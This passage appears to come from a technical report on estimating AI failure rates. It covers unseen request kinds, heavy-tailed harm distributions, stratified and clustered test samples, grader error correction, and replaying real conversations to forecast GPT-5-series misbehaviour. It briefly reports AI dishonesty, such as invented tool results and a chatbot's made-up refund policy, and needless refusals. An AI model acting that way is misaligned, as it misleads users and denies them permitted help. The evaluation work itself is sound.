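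This works because a fresh request is in the same position as one removed from the sample at random. The removed request's kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once, which is true of 600 of the 10,000 requests. A fresh request therefore has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind. In Koopman's second fleet, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the next surprise has about a 99% chance of being of a new kind, compared with almost zero in the first fleet.

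*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for the estimate that holds for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent. With 10,000 requests, the estimate is within 5.1 percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time. The error is usually much smaller, but a developer who relies on the guarantee can say only that between 1% and 11% of requests are of unseen kinds.

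The 6% is the estimated share of requests that are of unseen kinds, not a failure rate. If all 10,000 tests were clean, the bound of 3 in 10,000 on the overall failure rate includes these requests, so they can fail at most 0.5% of the time on average (0.03% divided by 6%). The rule of three gives the same bound when applied to the 600 one-off requests alone. Even with an average this low, the assistant could still fail every time on a few unseen kinds.

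Software testers can use the same estimate to decide when to stop looking for bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods that ecologists use to count insects in a rainforest, treating each path that an input can take through a program as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

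The fuzzer had found no crashes. Since a crash would count as a new species, Böhme treats these figures as estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability. They are far steadier than estimates based on the time since the last new path, which could jump by several orders of magnitude within seconds.

Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is harder than estimating their total probability. Böhme's formula gave an estimate of about 6,370 total paths after 12 hours, when the fuzzer had found 4,944. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

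The estimate also covers only inputs that the same fuzzer could produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes the residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, but only for attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

With a language model, someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. The estimate is close to 100% if every wording is its own kind, because nearly every request is then new, and close to zero if "medical questions" is a single kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They estimated the total probability of kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and it grew as they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 kinds by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.

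They divided another set of sensor data into still finer kinds, and kinds with fewer than five examples made up 95% of the probability. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that such blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weak evidence for that, because they chose how finely to divide both sets. A kind is useful if its members behave alike, because we can then learn something about the others by testing one.

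Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each kind by how serious an error would be, so that poor coverage of falls counts for more than poor coverage of walks. This helps with known kinds that are undertested, but it is impossible to assign a weight to a kind that nobody has thought of.

### The curse of rarity

Rare hazards are hard to learn from and to test for. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) define the curse of rarity as the problem that most data contain almost no information about the events that matter when those events are very rare. They contrast it with the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe them. In driving, weather, road layout and the behaviour of other drivers combine into a vast number of situations, and the dangerous ones hardly ever occur.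 Liu and Feng attribute the car industry's difficulty with the long tail of rare situations to this combination. A self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. Estimating its fatality rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate would take about 100 fatal crashes, or ten billion miles of driving.

Liu and Feng's main argument concerns training. A neural network learns in small steps, and the training program chooses the direction of each step by averaging over many examples. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are safety-critical and that the rest cancel out on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimated direction is then at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if the ordinary examples counted as zero. For example, if one moment of driving in a million is critical, the variance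 is at least a million times as large.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng think this is reasonable early in training, when the network is still close to random. The assumption seems less likely to hold for a network that already drives well in ordinary traffic, since ordinary examples then require hardly any adjustment. Setting those examples aside is also hard, because somebody has to recognise the critical ones, which include near misses as well as crashes.

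### Why the average harm comes out too low

Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure, so a developer who knows the failure rate exactly may still have no idea of the expected harm. Suppose that the cost of a failure follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails. No failure costs less than some minimum $m$, and the chance that one costs more than $x$ is $(m/x)^\alpha$. With an exponent $\alpha$ of 1.2, costs above $10 million are about 16 times rarer than costs above $1 million. The average cost is

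$$E[X] = m + \int_m^\infty \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = \frac{\alpha\, m}{\alpha - 1} \qquad \text{if } \alpha > 1$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit and the mean is infinite. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the general rule that the mean of $X^p$ is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than $p$. The variance depends on the mean of $X^2$, so it is infinite unless $\alpha$ is greater than 2.

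A sample average leaves out losses larger than any in the sample. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calls this missing part the hidden tail. For a Pareto distribution, the share of the mean that comes from losses above $K$ is $(m/K)^{\alpha-1}$. The last two columns below apply this formula to a sample whose largest loss is of median size.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Mean, in multiples of the minimum | Variance | Share of the mean beyond the largest of 100 losses | Beyond the largest of 10,000 |
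|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | Finite | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 3 | Infinite | 19% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 6 | Infinite | 44% | 20% |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite | – | – |

When the true mean is finite, the sample mean is still right on average. But most samples miss the giant losses, so their means are too low, and the few samples that include one have means that are far too high. With a tail exponent of 1.2, about five in six large samples have a mean below the true mean.

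More data improves the estimate of the mean only slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives a scaling rule in which the typical error of the mean of $n$ losses shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$ when the tail exponent $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. At $\alpha = 1.2$, halving the error takes 64 times as many losses, compared with four times as many observations for a thin-tailed quantity such as human height.

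Losses from AI systems may be becoming less frequent but larger. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The report's lead author works for an AI insurance company. Over roughly the same period, the worst cases became more expensive. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, with lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If the average harm per incident rose more than fivefold, the expected harm per use increased even though incidents became less frequent.

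However, the worst cases can get bigger without the tail getting heavier. The index of incidents doubled each year, and with a fixed tail exponent of 1.2, doubling the number of incidents makes the typical largest loss 1.8 times as big.

### Bounded harms and modelled tails

Every real distribution of harm has a finite mean because real harms have limits. A company can lose only what it owns, and a disaster can kill no more people than are alive. But a very high limit does little to make the sample mean reliable. Suppose the exponent is 1, the smallest loss is $1,000 and no loss can exceed $100 billion. The mean is then about $19,400, and typically half of it comes from losses larger than any in a sample of 10,000.

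Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, show how to use the limit in an estimate. They collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years, with a median of 76,000 deaths and an average of 4.9 million. To allow for worse epidemics than any on record, they converted each death toll $y$ into

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the smallest toll they consider and $H$ is the world's population. This hardly changes tolls far below $H$ but moves the upper limit to infinity, so that they could fit an unlimited power-law tail and then convert the result back. The corrected mean was 7 million deaths. For 565 armed conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a corrected mean at least 1.5 times the sample mean.

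Limits on individual losses can also make the total risk look smaller than it is when many losses share a cause. Taleb and Cirillo mention reinsurers, whose contracts cap each payout but may all cover the same source of risk. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a single defect could harm many customers at once. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the losses are independent. Dependence does affect the rest of the distribution of total losses, including the chance of a ruinous total.

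The epidemic study also shows that researchers can model a tail before the most extreme events occur. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) does this for driving. It proposes a single power-law formula for risky behaviour by human and automated drivers, to make simulated safety tests more realistic. Such models assume that the same process produces moderate and extreme cases. In a toy model in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), losses stay at zero until a system crosses a threshold and then follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so data from below the threshold would not reveal the tail's exponent above it.

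Showing that a harm tail is heavy requires data on many large losses. Cirillo and Taleb use several plots in their study of epidemics. The first shows the share of losses above $x$ on logarithmic axes, and it ends in a straight line of slope $-\alpha$ if the tail is Pareto. The second shows the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold. For a Pareto tail, this average rises in proportion to the threshold. With $\alpha = 1.2$, losses above $1 million exceed it by $5 million on average, and losses above $10 million exceed that by $50 million. For an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the average excess stays the same. A third plot shows the largest loss as a share of the total. If the mean is finite, this share shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

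The Hill estimator estimates the exponent $\alpha$ from the $k$ largest losses by averaging the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of them. Its standard error is roughly $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. With ten large losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range is about 0.5 to 1.9, so the mean could be finite or infinite. Even for epidemics, the mean could still be finite. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6, but an exponent above 1 is little more than one standard error away.

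Other distributions can look like a power law over part of their range, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns. The usual method, from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), is to test whether a power law fits the data and then whether an alternative fits better. One common alternative is the lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls off faster than any power law. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) applied the first test to artificial lognormal data and did not reject the power law in samples of fewer than about 300.

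When a developer has data on only a few serious losses, *R-BED* recommends a separate stress test. The developer describes a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many products share, and works out whether the system and the organisation could withstand it. The developer does not have to estimate how probable the scenario is.

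## Designing a representative test sample

Most of the calculations so far assume that the developer drew the test requests at random from a stated distribution, but few safety tests begin that way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use a fixed set of test data and 81% test only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. A fixed set can show that one model refuses more of the prompts in the set than another, but estimating a product's failure rate requires a sample of the inputs that the product will receive. Several choices in designing that sample can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

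### The population and where to find it

The developer first specifies which inputs the claim covers. For the chat assistant, these might be all the requests that users will send through the mobile app over the next three months. Specifying the app matters because apps usually add standing instructions and filters that are absent when a programmer calls the model directly.

Nobody can list requests that users haven't sent yet, so the developer samples from a substitute, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. Past traffic is usually the closest substitute, but a new product has none, so its developer has to write prompts or have a model generate them. A larger sample can't make up for gaps in the frame. If the frame leaves out 2% of requests, the system could handle all the others without failure and still have an overall failure rate of 2%.

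Public lists of harmful prompts are a poor sampling frame for ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The lists may still represent attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### What counts as one test

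An assistant's failure rate depends on whether it is measured per request, conversation, user or task. If the assistant fails on one request in 100,000 and a typical user sends 3,000 requests a year, about 3% of users will encounter a failure each year, or fewer if the same people encounter them repeatedly. Some failures appear only late in a long conversation, so single-prompt tests can't find them. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on single-turn exchanges.

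Whether the developer samples users or requests affects whose requests the sample represents. Suppose a tenth of users send half of all requests. If the developer picks users at random and takes one request from each, these heavy users supply about a tenth of the sample instead of half. The developer can avoid this by sampling at random from all requests, or by weighting each sampled request by the number of requests its user sent.

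A result for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, shows how easily a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. According to its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Kaur points out that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response. Readers can't calculate that rate from the card because it doesn't give the number of bad responses. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was bad, there were between four and 20 bad responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% (four out of 1,640) and 1.2% (20 out of 1,640).

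The share of prompts that produce at least one bad response also depends on how many times testers try each prompt. A prompt with a 10% chance of producing a bad response on each try has a 41% chance of producing at least one in five tries, and a more than 99% chance in 50 tries. Two developers can compare their shares only if they tried each prompt the same number of times.

### Giving more tests to the risky requests

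A random sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 100 from a category that makes up 1% of traffic. If most of the failures are in that category, the developer can learn more by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\, \hat{p}_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

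Here $W_h$ is the share of real traffic in stratum $h$, $n_h$ is the number of tests there, $p_h$ is the true failure rate and $\hat{p}_h$ is the observed one. One more test in a stratum reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\, p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. In the best allocation, this gain is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the developer could improve the estimate by moving a test from one stratum to another. The number of tests in each stratum should therefore be proportional to

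$$W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Neyman allocation gives each stratum a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. When tests differ in cost, the developer also divides by the square root of the stratum's cost per test. If only an expert can grade the risky answers, at nine times the usual price, the ratio of tests in the risky stratum to tests in the others is a third of what it would be if costs were equal.

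Suppose 1% of requests to the assistant are high-risk, such as those about drug doses or dangerous chemicals. If the assistant fails on 2% of these and on one in 100,000 of the rest, its overall failure rate is 2.1 in 10,000.

| | High-risk requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| True failure rate | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tests in a simple random sample of 10,000 | About 100 | About 9,900 |
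| Tests under the best allocation | 3,090 | 6,910 |
| Expected failures under the best allocation | 62 | 0.07 |

If the test finds 62 failures among the high-risk requests and none among the others, the raw failure rate is 62 in 10,000, about 30 times too high. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 62/3,090, or 2.0 in 10,000. Its standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, is 0.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.45 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 100,000 requests to match that precision. The gain comes from oversampling the high-risk requests, since fixing the two groups at their proportional shares of exactly 100 and 9,900 tests would hardly reduce the standard error.

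The formula uses failure rates that the developer doesn't know yet, but a rough guess from a pilot test or an earlier model is usually good enough. In this example, an even split between the two strata gives a standard error only 7% above the minimum.

Oversampling helps less if the developer needs an upper confidence bound. The ordinary requests produced no failures in 6,910 tests, but they could still contribute up to 4.3 failures per 10,000 requests, twice the whole estimate. Bounding each stratum at 97.5% confidence and adding the weighted results gives an overall bound of about 8 in 10,000, while a simple random sample with two failures, its most likely result, gives about 6 in 10,000. A developer who wants a low bound therefore has to test the ordinary requests heavily as well, or find another reason to believe they are safe.

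The developer can find the weights by running a classifier over real traffic. The classifier needn't be accurate as long as its labels define the strata. If it labels a dangerous request as ordinary, that request counts towards the failure rate of the ordinary stratum, which makes the sample less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. If high-risk requests later become twice as common, the developer can change the weights without running new tests, provided that the kinds of requests within each stratum haven't changed. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend combining benchmark results with real-world prevalence, and they show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied deployment risk.

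### Prompts from the same template

Prompts written from one template are not independent, because a model's response depends mainly on what they share. If 25 prompts ask for a fraudulent email and differ only in the name of the bank, a model that has learned to refuse this kind of fraud will refuse nearly all of them.

The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures this similarity. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. If each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ outcomes has a variance made up of $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their average is

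$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. For families of 25 tests with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 10,000 such tests are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

To bound the failure rate after a clean run, Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 400 families of 25, the bound is about 6 in 10,000. Putting 2,900 into the rule of three, which Kaur calls a rough approximation, raises the bound from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. The two adjusted bounds differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on how likely a whole family is to produce no failures.

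The correlation varies widely between kinds of test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two tests of ability and found 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates of school maths problems with different names and numbers, and 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual error bars stayed about as wide as before, so the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation for safety prompts could be inside or outside this range, so developers need to measure it on their own tests.

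A test with few families provides little information about how much families differ. Qiu tried to correct the error bars by resampling whole families from the test itself. This raised coverage to 85% for the ten maths templates, but coverage was zero for programming tasks from a single project. Estimating the correlation from other data restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much precision a typical new system's score would lose, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

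Spreading the tests evenly over nearly all the groups makes the score more precise. In Qiu's study, five programming tasks from each of eight projects gave a slightly more precise score than 40 tasks drawn at random. Only ten projects had at least five tasks, so choosing eight of them came close to stratifying by project. But Qiu gave each of these projects the same chance of selection regardless of size and didn't weight the results, which lowered the average score by three or four percentage points.

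### More prompts or more repeats

Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. With $k$ prompts and $r$ answers to each, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

and it can't exceed $k/\rho$, however many answers the developer samples. For a fixed number of answers, the developer gets the best estimate of the overall failure rate by using a new prompt every time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for testing each prompt many times. Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. With three answers per prompt, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few answers per prompt can hide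 large differences between models.

The extra repeats alone can't explain this result, because three answers per prompt have the same expected score as a hundred. The deeper test's results are about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS on the shallow test's scale. The gap is too large to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests, such as the grading.

Broadwater also found that adding answers beyond about 20 to 50 per prompt did little to reduce the uncertainty, as the formula predicts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 90 prompts have an effective sample size of 171 with 20 answers each and 178 with 100 answers each. By then the developer knows the failure rate on those 90 prompts very well, but still has only five prompts per risk category.

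Whether repeats are worthwhile depends on what a new prompt costs. If finding or writing a prompt costs $C$ and each graded answer costs $c$, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

By Broadwater's estimate, 50 graded answers to each of 225 prompts cost $0.95 per model. The same money would pay for one answer to each of 11,250 prompts, which at a correlation of 0.5 would raise the effective sample size from 441 to 11,250. A developer who can draw prompts from logs for almost nothing should therefore use each one once. But if a person has to write each prompt, even at 84 cents each, the optimum under the formula is about 100 answers per prompt. Some forecasts for large deployments also require repeated answers, to estimate the elicitation probability of individual prompts.

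Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by traffic volume and forecasts about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This forecast applies only to traffic split equally among the 18 risk categories. To forecast failures for a general assistant, the developer would have to weight each category by its share of real requests, most of which would fall into none of the categories.

### When the grader makes mistakes

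A language model graded Broadwater's tests, as is now common, and the comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS changes with the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

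Even with a fixed definition of failure, a grader that wrongly flags a small share of harmless answers (its false-positive rate) can produce more false flags than correct ones when failures are rare. Suppose that the assistant's true failure rate is one in 10,000 and that the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless answers. About nine flags in ten are false, and the flagged rate is 11 times the true failure rate. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

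If the grader's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true rate}$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

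In the example, this is (0.0011 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or one in 10,000. Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers. They then use the relation to convert the tolerated failure rate into a flagged rate. They certify a model only if its flagged rate is far enough below that figure to allow for sampling error and uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates.

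The correction works best when failures are common. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones. When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate makes the corrected failure rate badly wrong. If the grader flags 1.1 harmless answers in 1,000 but the developer believes it flags 1.0, the corrected failure rate is twice the true rate. If the grader actually flags 0.9, the corrected failure rate is zero.

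To estimate this false-positive rate with a standard error of one in 10,000, people would have to label 100,000 harmless answers. If they instead labeled 100,000 random answers, they would find about ten failures and could estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.3 in 10,000. Whenever the automatic grader's false-positive rate is higher than the failure rate, human labels are more useful for measuring failures directly than for calibrating the grader.

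An automatic grader is much more useful if people treat the answers it flags as a separate stratum. In the example, they would check all 1,100 flagged answers, about 9% of which are real failures, and a random sample of the rest. This removes the false alarms, but missed failures are harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged answers are failures, people would have to grade about 30,000 randomly chosen ones by hand and find no failures.

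A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would be low for a system in actual use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assesses each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. If a grader with these error rates were used to find failures that occur once in 10,000 answers, about one flag in 130 would be a real failure. Zhang and colleagues treated the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so their figures leave out any harmful conversations that both systems missed.

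In a guide for developers who build products on its models, Anthropic has advised using many automatically graded questions rather than fewer hand-graded ones. This is sensible when a product fails on 10% of requests and the grader is wrong about 1% of them, but it is bad advice when failures are rarer than the grader's mistakes.

### Error bars and what to report

The usual 95% error bar is the observed rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ and $n$ is the sample size. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are usually much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend Bayesian and other methods designed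 for small samples.

When failures are rare, even thousands of tests may be too few for the normal approximation to be accurate, because its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. If a test run has no failures, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, whether the developer ran ten tests or 10,000. Claude 2 failed on four of 328 prompts, for which the approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 2.4%, while the exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%.

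Ignoring the correlation between tests also makes error bars too small. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each family of related questions as a unit. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually publish. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

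Miller also advises comparing two models on the same questions. Suppose the old version of the assistant fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, the new version fails on 80, and 75 of these failures are on the same prompts. Then 25 prompts cause only the old version to fail, and five cause only the new one to fail. The difference of 20 failures has a standard error of about 5.5, so the improvement is clear. If each version had been tested on its own random set of 10,000 prompts, the standard error would have been about 13, and the same difference could easily have been due to chance.

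Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends that safety tests measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be, even when the user means no harm, as with a question about the right dose of a drug. Most benchmarks measure much less. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Most also report a single figure without a confidence interval. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests people designed.

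A model that refused every request would score perfectly on most tests for harmful answers. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* therefore asks researchers applying for grants to count needless refusals as failures too, and to state precisely what passes and what fails.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating the failure rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. This is cautious if the benchmark resembles real use or is easier. But a benchmark of deliberately harmful prompts can have a failure rate far above the rate in ordinary traffic, as in the stratified example, where the raw rate was 62 in 10,000. A margin doesn't correct this difference, so the results still need to be weighted to match ordinary traffic.

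Developers could publish most of the necessary figures at no extra cost. Kaur's template for reporting a clean run includes the unit of testing, the exact numbers of tests and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation within families. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one rate of harmful answers reported with both the number of failures and the number of tests, and none reported with the correlation. Kaur also wants developers to register their harm categories and decision rules before testing. Otherwise, someone could choose a definition of failure after seeing Broadwater's results and report that Gemma fails 2.5 times or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, based on the same 18,000 answers.

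## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

Even a well-designed sample contains only requests that people sent before the release, and the new version's users may want different things. Suppose the chat assistant is about to gain a calendar tool. In a small trial, one in 1,000 requests involved the calendar, so about ten of the developer's 10,000 tests do too. After the launch, calendar requests make up a fifth of the traffic.

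| | Calendar requests | All other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tests | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Number of tests | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of deployment traffic | 20% | 80% |
| Share of deployment divided by share of tests | 200 | 0.8 |

If the assistant fails on 10% of calendar requests and on nothing else, the tests have a 35% chance of finding no failures. The developer would then report a bound of 3 in 10,000, but the assistant would fail on 2% of requests in deployment, or 20 million times a day. Kaur points out that the gap could be even larger without an assumption linking the two distributions.

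### Reweighting and the overlap it needs

A developer who knows both distributions can correct for the difference. If $T(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in the tests, $D(x)$ its probability in deployment and $e(x)$ its elicitation probability, the failure rate in deployment is

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x T(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{T(x)}\,e(x)$$

The developer can estimate the failure rate in deployment by multiplying each test result by the weight $D(x)/T(x)$ and taking the average. A failure on a calendar request counts as 200 failures, and any other failure counts as 0.8. The assumption that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests means that no weight exceeds ten.

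Reweighting can't make up for missing tests. Calendar requests are a fifth of deployment traffic, but only ten of the tests cover them. If all ten are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% for calendar requests and so about 5% for deployment as a whole. If the tests had included no calendar requests, computing their weight would have meant dividing by zero, and the developer couldn't have ruled out that the assistant fails on all of them. The bound for deployment would then be at least 20%, no matter how many tests of other requests were clean. Reweighting therefore requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests. For the estimate to be precise, that chance must be reasonably large.

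The developer also needs to forecast the future mix of requests and assume that requests within each group will resemble those in the tests. People who volunteer for a calendar trial may ask for simpler things than the public does later.

### How far attack benchmarks are from ordinary chat

Public attack benchmarks have little overlap with ordinary use. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another far more than they resemble real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants. This held whether similarity was measured by shared words (0.18 against 0.057) or by meaning, as represented by a small neural network (0.19 against 0.055).

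These figures show that the benchmarks are narrow, but a collection of recipes would also be narrower than general chat. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together are not enough to establish what deployment looks like. It is also hard to infer much from their distance to the real queries, since two benchmarks built for similar purposes are about as far apart.

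LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, so how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks remains unknown. Kaur would rather see researchers collect real attack traffic than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

### How deployment simulation works

A developer with a product already in use can avoid most of the reweighting by testing the new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

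1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This is the prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
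5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Freezing the graders stops anyone from adjusting the definition of a failure to fit the outcome. It also means the comparison tests how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. If the graders wrongly flag the same share of harmless answers before and after the release, the forecast can look accurate even though both failure rates are too high.

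The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of the OpenAI reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers could check a forecast for each model after the first. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models and conversations with attached files.

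The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. OpenAI did not have these later forecasts when it decided to release the model.

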